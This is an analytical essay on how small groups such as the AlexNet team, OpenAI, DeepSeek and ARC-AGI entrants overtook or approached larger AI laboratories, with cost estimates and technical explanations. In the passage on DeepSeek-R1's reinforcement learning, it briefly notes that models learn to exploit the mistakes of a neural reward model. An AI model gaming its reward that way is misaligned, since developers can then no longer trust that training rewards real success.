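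The University of Toronto announced the sale in March 2013, five months after Krizhevsky presented the results to a sceptical audience in Florence. The price was a little less than the example group spends in a year. The method was already public, so Google was paying mainly for people. According to MIT Technology Review, the researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated around the time Google later bought DeepMind that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students.

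The sale solved a shortage of hardware for the three, who had led for a few months with two gaming cards and could use thousands at Google. They wrote in their paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Hinton told reporters he was joining Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation", according to AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013).

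### OpenAI and Google's transformer

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students, left Google to help found OpenAI in late 2015. OpenAI was then a nonprofit. In 2017 it spent about $29 million, including about $8 million on cloud computing. DeepMind, by then part of Google's parent company, had costs of about $440 million that year.

Also in 2017, Google researchers published the transformer. The largest model in their paper trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, so almost any laboratory could try the design. OpenAI had been experimenting with language models trained on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. According to Big Think, one of its researchers told Wired that two weeks with the transformer had brought more progress than the previous two years.

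OpenAI then kept the design almost unchanged and enlarged it. GPT-1 learned to predict the next token in a collection of books, and its developers trained it further for each task. GPT-2 learned from a larger collection of web pages and could attempt some tasks without further training. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute | Cost at one fixed rental price |
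|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 8 × 10^19 FLOP | about $1,200 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | about $30,000 |
| GPT-3 | Summer 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | about $4.7 million |

The compute figures for GPT-1 and GPT-3 come from OpenAI, and the one for GPT-2 is an outside estimate. The costs are not OpenAI's actual bills. They assume that every run used the V100, an Nvidia chip of the period, at 2.8 × 10^13 useful FLOP per second and $1.50 an hour:

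3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) = 3.1 million GPU-hours

3.1 million GPU-hours × $1.50 = $4.7 million

GPT-3's final run therefore cost about as much as the example group's largest run would. If the run's share of research compute was similar to the 10% to 23% that Denain and Wu later found at three companies, developing GPT-3 took $20 million to $50 million of compute, which the example group could afford in one or two years.

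In 2020 GPT-3, given a few examples, got 86.4% right on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The previous record was 68.0%. GPT-3's lead in general language ability lasted about a year and a half. In late 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia together, and then DeepMind, announced larger models that beat it on many standard tests, and Google followed with PaLM in April 2022.

### How hard Google was trying

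Google was working on language models throughout. In early 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot with 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2, trained on 8.5 times as much data. Patel and Nishball (2023) write in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Meena was briefly the best large language model in the world, and that training it took more than 14 times as much computation as training GPT-2. GPT-3 then took at most 11 times as much as Meena, by the estimates in the table, and about ten times as much as T5, the largest language model Google released in 2019.

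OpenAI spent more than Google on this problem. It didn't need a private multiplier, because it used a method Google had published and its training run was about ten times the size of Google's. OpenAI's secret, if it had one, was its belief that a much larger transformer would be much more useful, and even that was partly public because OpenAI published its scaling laws for language models in January 2020.

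Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave much the same explanation in December 2025. He said the company had "messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper and by not scaling up compute, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He added that Google had been too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it".

David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and later at Google, blames Google's failure to make GPT-3 on the way it divided its compute internally, through what he calls the "Brain Credit Marketplace". His account comes from Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an automated summary of a podcast interview, so the details are uncertain. But the explanation is plausible, because an organisation that spreads its hardware over many researchers can own far more than a rival and still put less into any one model.

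Luan and Brin were both judging Google's decision after it had turned out badly. In 2019 the mistake was less clear. Language models invented facts, had no obvious product and might have stopped improving. Bill Gates still doubted that they could work when Altman and Greg Brockman visited him in 2022, and he would change his mind only if a model could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right, as Metz and colleagues relate.

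### How small OpenAI really was

OpenAI had much more money behind it when it trained GPT-3 than in 2018, so the usual account, that it staked much of a small budget on scaling, fits the earlier organisation better. Development compute of $20 million to $50 million would have been about as much as the whole organisation spent in 2017. In 2018 Elon Musk, one of its main backers, left after failing to take control, and OpenAI urgently needed money. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

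OpenAI overtook Google using money and computers from another large company, Microsoft. Its main risk was choosing the wrong approach, because it put its best people and its largest training run into one approach instead of spreading them over many, as Google did. A group without such a backer could have copied the approach but would have struggled to pay for the training.

OpenAI released its best-known success, ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, and within a year 100 million people were using it every week. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, and had beaten GPT-3 with PaLM, so at first OpenAI's lead over Google was in releasing a product more than in capability. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023, but many people still thought it had lost the race, and three months after ChatGPT's release its shares were down 11%. In April 2023 Google's parent company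 merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

No one bought OpenAI, but it grew, and some of its researchers left to start a competitor. Microsoft invested another $2 billion before ChatGPT's release. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, thought the Microsoft deal was making the laboratory too commercial. He and other researchers tried to have Altman removed, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, which later raised $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the large laboratories that a new small group would have to overtake.

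### Whether these are selected successes

People remember AlexNet and GPT-3 because they won. We can't use a list of winners to work out how often small groups win, because it leaves out the groups that tried and failed.

The ImageNet contest allows a partial check, because its organisers recorded the losers too. Of the 21 entries from 2010 to 2012, 14 came only from universities and public research institutes, and one of those 14 won the classification task. Over the six contests from 2010 to 2015, company laboratories won four times (NEC, in a team with two universities, then Xerox, Google and Microsoft). Small groups won the other two, both in the two years before Google's first win. This suggests that small groups had a real chance, but mainly before the richest companies had committed themselves. These results can't be used to estimate the odds today, because no company in the contest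 was spending nearly as much as laboratories now spend on language models.

No one kept a similar record of attempts to beat Google at language. OpenAI could not have matched DeepMind across the whole of AI research, so it made sense to bet on one idea, even one that would probably fail. Other small groups have the same incentive, and most of their bets presumably fail without producing a famous paper. DeepMind started in 2010 with about $2.25 million from its first major investor, and Google bought it for $650 million before it produced AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. Its success could be credited to a small group or to Google, depending on whether one counts from its founding or from the sale.

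The two successes are also not independent. Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that he was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. Hsu reports that AlexNet began with Sutskever's belief that neural networks would improve with more data. OpenAI's language models rested on much the same idea, so both successes may have come from the same unusually good early judgement.

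The selection objection weakens any claim about how often small groups overtake large ones. It affects the explanation of how Toronto and OpenAI did it less, because that explanation rests on what their rivals were working on. Google had not entered the ImageNet contest, and its largest language model before GPT-3 used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3. To repeat what Toronto and OpenAI did, the example group would need a problem on which no large laboratory is yet spending much more than $25 million a year on compute.

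## DeepSeek: near the frontier on a smaller budget

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou attached to a Chinese hedge fund, chose a problem on which the largest laboratories were already spending billions, whereas Toronto and OpenAI had overtaken Google on problems to which Google was giving little of its hardware. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips if good models were this cheap to train.

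### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous price is a calculation in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), not a figure from the company's accounts.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

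DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, so it covers only those two months' share of the hardware's cost. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, puts R1's separate training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. Of this, $202,000 went on R1-Zero (an experimental first version), $10,000 on producing training examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. R1's training started from V3's finished base model, so the two models together cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

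DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 12% to 23% of research compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, developing V3 and R1 took $26 million to $48 million of compute. Renting the 2,048 GPUs for a full year would cost $36 million, which is within that range. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and more than 150 others. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At those rates, 170 people would cost $17 million to $34 million a year. On these assumptions, DeepSeek spent $43 million to $82 million, which is about one to two years of the example group's budget and roughly ten times the advertised price.

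In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a far higher estimate, about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers alone. That figure covers hardware for every purpose, including serving users, and the chips last several years. If the estimate is right, the hardware still cost hundreds of millions of dollars for each year of use, so we can learn little from DeepSeek's success about what a group like the example could do.

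### Where the savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This is possible because it is a mixture of experts: most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router scores every expert against the token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds their outputs together, weighted by score. Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, so pre-training V3 took

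6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If V3 had used every parameter for every token, its training run would have needed 18 times as much computation. This figure overstates the saving, because such a model would probably have been better than V3. The fair comparison is with a smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token and performs as well as V3.

A mixture of experts is harder to train because the router can keep choosing the same few experts, in which case the others learn little and the GPUs that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowered that number slightly if the expert had too much work and raised it if the expert had too little. The number affects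 only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

The experts are also on different servers, so each token has to travel between them over the H800's slow connections. By DeepSeek's account, the GPUs would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers scheduled both to happen at once and limited each token to four servers. Dividing the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the GPU-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each GPU, a little less than the 4 × 10^14 assumed for the example group.

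A second saving is in memory. To write the next token, a transformer looks back at all the earlier ones. For each of these it keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With long texts this store, the KV cache, takes up much of a GPU's memory and limits how many users it can serve. V3 keeps one much shorter list per token:

c = W × h

Here h is the model's internal description of the token, and W is a learned matrix that compresses it into c. Two other learned matrices turn c back into keys and values. The model stores only c and a small key that records the token's position. DeepSeek reports that this works about as well as ordinary attention. The main benefit is that the finished model is cheaper to run. This also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to write millions of long answers during training.

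DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Numbers this short cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make all the values that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 for the signals passing through the network. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with an error that reached nearly 2% in one test, so the software moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

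### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

R1's training used questions whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the submission against tests. Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to score answers, because models learn to exploit that network's mistakes in long training runs. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

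The usual algorithm for this kind of training, PPO, needs a value model, a second network that predicts from an unfinished answer how good the result will be. It is usually about as large as the model in training, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Its task is also especially hard when a model reasons at length, since the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, does without a value model. The model answers each question 16 times, and the software compares the answers with one another:

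advantage = (answer's reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much one step can change the model. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, so training needs difficult questions that the model can sometimes answer correctly.

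GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly its lower cost. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

R1-Zero had no other training on top of the base model. Over 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without having seen examples of this. But it mixed Chinese with English and was poor at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added about 800,000 worked examples, thousands of conversational samples prepared with human help, and further reinforcement learning. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7%. The AIME score rose only slightly, to 79.8%.

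DeepSeek published all these methods and released both models' parameters. It didn't invent mixtures of experts, which Google researchers had used in language models years before. Publication made DeepSeek's own improvements available to rivals with far more hardware, so any multiplier it gained from them did not stay private.

### How far R1 was behind o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. R1 came out about four months after the preview and six and a half weeks after the full version. DeepSeek had already shown an early version, R1-Lite, in November. The R1 paper compares R1 with the full o1, using scores OpenAI had reported.

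| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, easier competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Codeforces rating, competitive programming | 2,029 | 2,061 |

R1 and o1 were about equal, except that o1 was better at science. But OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1's release and claimed that it scored 96.7% on the same AIME questions, so DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI.

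DeepSeek does seem to have used less compute for R1 than OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^24 for R1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. If it is right, R1 was about ten times as compute-efficient, but part of that gain came from progress shared across the field. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, seven months account for a factor of 1.9 to 3.8. The remaining factor of roughly 3 to 5 would be DeepSeek's own advantage, which isn't far from the 2.3 that Mertens and colleagues found when they compared DeepSeek with a group of small developers.

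DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's results that reasoning at length improves a model's answers. OpenAI hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek still had to work one out, and it developed GRPO itself. But it didn't have to spend money finding out whether the approach could work.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026

In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on one widely used index of model quality. CNBC, citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. According to Bloomberg Opinion, a member of Moonshot's team later said this wasn't "an official number". The sum is plausible for a final run. Moonshot had said that the underlying K2 model had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That training would take about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and cost just under $5 million at the speed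 and price of V3's training. But as with DeepSeek's figure, we can't infer from it how much was spent on the work before the final run.

Moonshot's next large release, Kimi K3, came closer to the frontier than many people in the industry had expected. Gordon reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who had thought a Chinese model would take at least six more months to get this close to the best American ones.

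DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and released the finished V4-Pro in August. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing reports in Chinese. V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons and lost 162. That is a clear win, but DeepSeek ran the test itself, and it covered only one rival and one kind of writing.

In September DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model that it said outperformed V4-Pro, and began sending V4-Pro's users to it. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The lower number for reading suits agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task, because they reread the same material many times. According to DeepSeek's Chinese announcement (2026), the KV cache, which stores data about the text a model has already processed, is 437 times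 smaller than in the company's first model.

These changes made the model very cheap to use. Its off-peak price is $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Franzen found that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price more than a clear lead in intelligence.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, fit that description. The Korean news site OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that without tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. When both could search and run code, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6. V4.1-Flash also beat Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of practical computer work. So it can match or beat some American models when it has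 tools, but its knowledge and reasoning are weaker without them.

DeepSeek improved the model again in October, raising its best score on the same exam from 39.1 to 42.6, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was trying out a larger model, V4.1-Pro, on some users. The article's main evidence was one developer's private 50-task test, on which the score had risen from 24 to 32.

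By then DeepSeek was no longer small by any measure used here. It had never taken outside investment before 2026, but OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan in June and about 100 billion in October. The total, around $21 billion, is over 400 times what the example group spends in a year. Most of the money is reportedly for data centres, so a company that came close to the frontier with clever engineering is now buying hardware as its larger rivals do. In November it limited free use because it was short of chips. It has also begun serving V4.1-Flash at scale on processors from the Chinese company Huawei, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

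### Whether the gap is closing

DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models' parameters, so how far open-weight models trail the frontier roughly indicates how well the two companies are keeping up. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. In April 2026, it described the lag as roughly constant on its index of capabilities. It also found that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two averages cover different periods and different sets of models, but both show a lag.

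Tang Jie, one of the heads of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), said before Kimi K3 came out that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Hardware is one reason to take this seriously. Jefferies analysts cited by Bloomberg Opinion found that China's largest cloud companies invested 82% less than their American counterparts from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy and China can't quickly make enough of its own. K3 is evidence against a widening gap, but one strong release doesn't settle which way the trend is going.

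Some of the followers' progress may also have come from the leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. DeepSeek had earlier been suspected of doing the same with OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek hadn't added such text on purpose.

DeepSeek's record suggests that cost is less of an obstacle for the example group. V3's pre-training run was slightly smaller than the largest run the group can afford, and R1's reinforcement learning would take less than 1% of the group's yearly budget. But DeepSeek used its savings to match a model that OpenAI had already released, and a private multiplier of 3 to 5 is far below the 140 that the group would need to match Grok 4 by method alone. R1-Zero is the best evidence, if there is any, that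 a small group could overtake the large laboratories. The training that turned a base model into a reasoning model cost about $200,000, and the group could now start from an open-weight base. Many small groups could have paid for this decisive step, but they would have had to think of it before OpenAI did and have a strong enough base model.

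## Small teams that led on narrow tests

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier on general capability without passing it. On single tests, much smaller teams have done better, and a few briefly held first place. Most of these cases involve ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles on which language models did badly for years. Some teams wrote software around the laboratories' models, and others trained a tiny network for the puzzles alone. A third approach, which has worked mainly in mathematics, is to train a small open-weight model further at little cost.

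### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two tries, and every cell of the answer must be right.

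*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle whose grids contain shapes that a person might see as spaceships. Each ship has coloured particles inside it, at the exhaust end. In the output grid, the particles stick out from the nose instead, which makes the ship longer in its direction of travel. To find this rule from three examples, a solver has to tell a ship's inside from its outline and see which way it points. Land's system got the puzzle wrong all 29 times.

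ARC Prize, a nonprofit, maintains the puzzles and runs yearly contests. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder and less vulnerable to programs that try huge numbers of rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with games that a system has to explore. ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each: a public one, a private one for the contest, and a "semi-private" one for the leaderboard. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private set off the internet but has to send it to companies whose models it tests. Scores on the public set are weaker evidence, because a developer can tune a system on those puzzles and the answers may be in a model's training data.

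The puzzles are harder for people than the leaderboard suggests. The leaderboard gives a human panel 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the same data that the average participant solved at most 53%.

### Harnesses around the laboratories' models

A harness is software that calls a model repeatedly, checks its answers and selects among them. On 20 November 2025 Poetiq, a startup of six people, announced that it had passed Google on ARC-AGI-2 with a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that ARC Prize later verified a score of 54% on the semi-private puzzles, at $30.57 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more expensive reasoning system, had scored 45% at $77.16 a puzzle.

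Poetiq did no training of its own. The Tom's Guide article *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3* describes Poetiq's harness as a loop that generates, critiques, refines and verifies an answer. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of repetition a refinement loop and considers it the main theme of the year's work on the puzzles.

The example pairs make it possible to check a proposed rule. In a harness by the researcher Eric Pang, a model writes Python programs that might express the rule. The harness runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. If they differ, the harness returns the results to the model, which revises the program. Jeremy Berman's harness does the same with rules in ordinary language. But a rule can pass this check and still be wrong, because several rules may fit the examples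 and give different outputs for the new grid.

ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro by itself scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. Adding Poetiq's harness raised the score by 23 percentage points and made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 a puzzle. The method therefore worked with more than one model, although it needed a model that already knew enough about such puzzles.

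### How Land's system chooses an answer

Johan Land, an independent researcher working alone, found that a model tended to stay close to its early ideas when revising them. His system instead collects up to 29 separate answers, and most of its work goes into making them different from one another.

| Form of the puzzle | What the model does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reads the grids as numbers separated by commas and writes out the answer | 8 |
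| Image | Looks at a slightly distorted picture of the grids | 10 |
| Code | Writes a program that turns the input into the output | 11 |

The three forms suit different puzzles. Seven of the ten image attempts found a rule that amounted to magnifying a small region, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. Only programs solved another puzzle, whose rule involved tracing the edges of shapes.

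If the first eight answers largely agree, the system stops there. It stopped early on 37 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles and got 36 of them right. Without that early agreement, it collects all 29 answers and passes them, with the reasoning behind each, to three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that act as judges. Each judge picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The system uses the two grids with the most points as its two tries.

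Choosing the most common answer can fail on hard puzzles because the models often make the same mistake. On one grid, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges found that the attempts differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used the two tries to cover both possibilities. Over the public set, the judges solved seven more grids than choosing the most common answer would have. They solved one more by combining parts of several wrong answers. They also missed 17 grids for which at least one attempt was correct.

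ARC Prize ran Land's system on the semi-private puzzles and announced on 3 February 2026 that it had scored 72.9%, at $38.99 a puzzle. The next entries on the leaderboard were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with 54.2% and Poetiq's harness with 54.0%. With only 120 puzzles, luck could easily move a score by about eight points either way, so the 0.2-point gap between OpenAI and Poetiq doesn't show which system is better. Land's lead of almost 19 points is too large for luck to explain, even though it comes from one run.

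### Why these leads were short

Land's system depends heavily on a rival's product, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which produced 21 of the 29 answers and did all the judging. On the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and the rest ran into usage limits, timeouts and server errors. For the semi-private run, OpenAI's privacy setting switched off the tool that let the model test its programs as it wrote them, so Land's system used a weaker version of that step. Land also warns that providers can change or withdraw a model without notice.

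A team that builds on an open-weight model doesn't risk losing access to it. According to The Decoder, Poetiq has reported its own score of over 40% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for less than a cent a puzzle, using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In ARC-AGI-3's first prize round, ARC Prize gave second and third place to harnesses built around Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B and run on local hardware. These teams still need a large company to train and release the model, and open-weight models are usually weaker than the ones these companies sell.

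A laboratory can also respond with its next model, and so far this has ended every one of the harnesses' leads.

| Small entrant | Score | Passed by | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview, over 75% | Less than a month |
| Poetiq | 54.0% on ARC-AGI-2, verified 5 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | Less than a month |
| Land | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, 3 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% | Nine days |

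Berman's score comes from ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) notes that Berman and Pang later built stronger harnesses for ARC-AGI-2, and that Gemini 3 overtook those as well.

The dates make the leads look a little shorter than they were. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, about two months before Google passed it. The systems can also be compared on cost. The first laboratory system to pass Berman, o3-preview, cost around $200 a puzzle. But the laboratory had the cost advantage over Poetiq, since the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 a puzzle, a sixteenth of what Poetiq's harness cost to run.

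Poetiq responded by putting GPT-5.2 inside its harness and reported 75%, according to The Decoder. So a team with a good harness can regain the lead each time a better model comes out, at least for a while. Land expects the benefit to shrink as models improve. ARC Prize expects laboratories to build general versions of these harnesses into their own products. Customers would then get the improvement without buying from the small team.

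There is little evidence that the harnesses would help with other kinds of work. ARC Prize said the harnesses it had seen were specific to one domain, and Land writes that his paper contains no evidence of transfer beyond ARC-AGI. The closest evidence is his system's score of 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, which he hadn't used in designing it, but those are easier puzzles of the same kind.

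### Tiny networks trained for the puzzles

Jolicoeur-Martineau and other researchers have worked without language models. In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has about 25,000 times as many. Sapient claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than several famous language models had scored, and said the design imitated how the brain works at several speeds. A slow module plans and a fast one works out details. Together they produce an answer and an estimate of whether it is finished. If it isn't, the network tries again, starting from its previous work.

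ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) describes an unusually thorough outside check. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small network, and 2% on those in ARC-AGI-2, which it considered no real progress. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

The brain-like design mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted without tuning, came within about five percentage points of its score. Repeated revision mattered far more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better even when limited to one pass at test time.

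ARC Prize also found that HRM mostly learned each test puzzle's rule separately, from that puzzle's own example pairs. The training data included these pairs, though not the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

HRM's software shows how narrow the result is. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the puzzle's example pairs. It learned during training which rule goes with which number, so it can't solve a puzzle with a new number until it is trained again.

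### The recursion, step by step

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented a simpler and better version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal and is the paper's only author. TRM has 7 million parameters in a single network f with two layers, and it keeps three things in memory: the question x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z. One round of recursion is

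z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

In a Sudoku, the current answer, y, would be a filled-in grid that may contain mistakes, while the notes, z, hold intermediate results that don't correspond to any grid. The network updates the notes six times, using the question and the current answer, and then uses the notes to correct the answer. The same network can do both jobs because its input includes the question only when it is updating the notes.

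Each attempt consists of three such rounds, or 21 passes through the network. During training, the software then compares y with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters, tracing the errors back through only the last round to save memory. The next attempt starts from the y and z that the previous one left, and there can be up to 16 attempts. At test time TRM always makes all 16, for a total of 336 passes. Since each pass goes through two layers, this is as many layer computations as one pass through a 672-layer network, but the software only has to fit the parameters of two layers.

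On Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles, a two-layer network solved 87.4% of very hard test puzzles and a four-layer one solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the few examples they have, though she says she has no theory to explain why recursion works so well.

Training TRM for the ARC-AGI puzzles took about three days on four H100s, or about 288 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for the example group, that would cost about $576. Earlier experiments would add to the cost, but a group with $25 million for compute could repeat the run more than 40,000 times.

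Her paper sets TRM beside the systems available that autumn. TRM's scores are for the public puzzles.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting (OpenAI) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| A harness around Grok 4 | 79.6% | 29.4% |

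TRM beat several well-known models with a tiny fraction of their parameters, and ARC Prize gave the TRM paper first prize. But Grok 4 was already well ahead, so TRM never had a capability lead on ARC-AGI.

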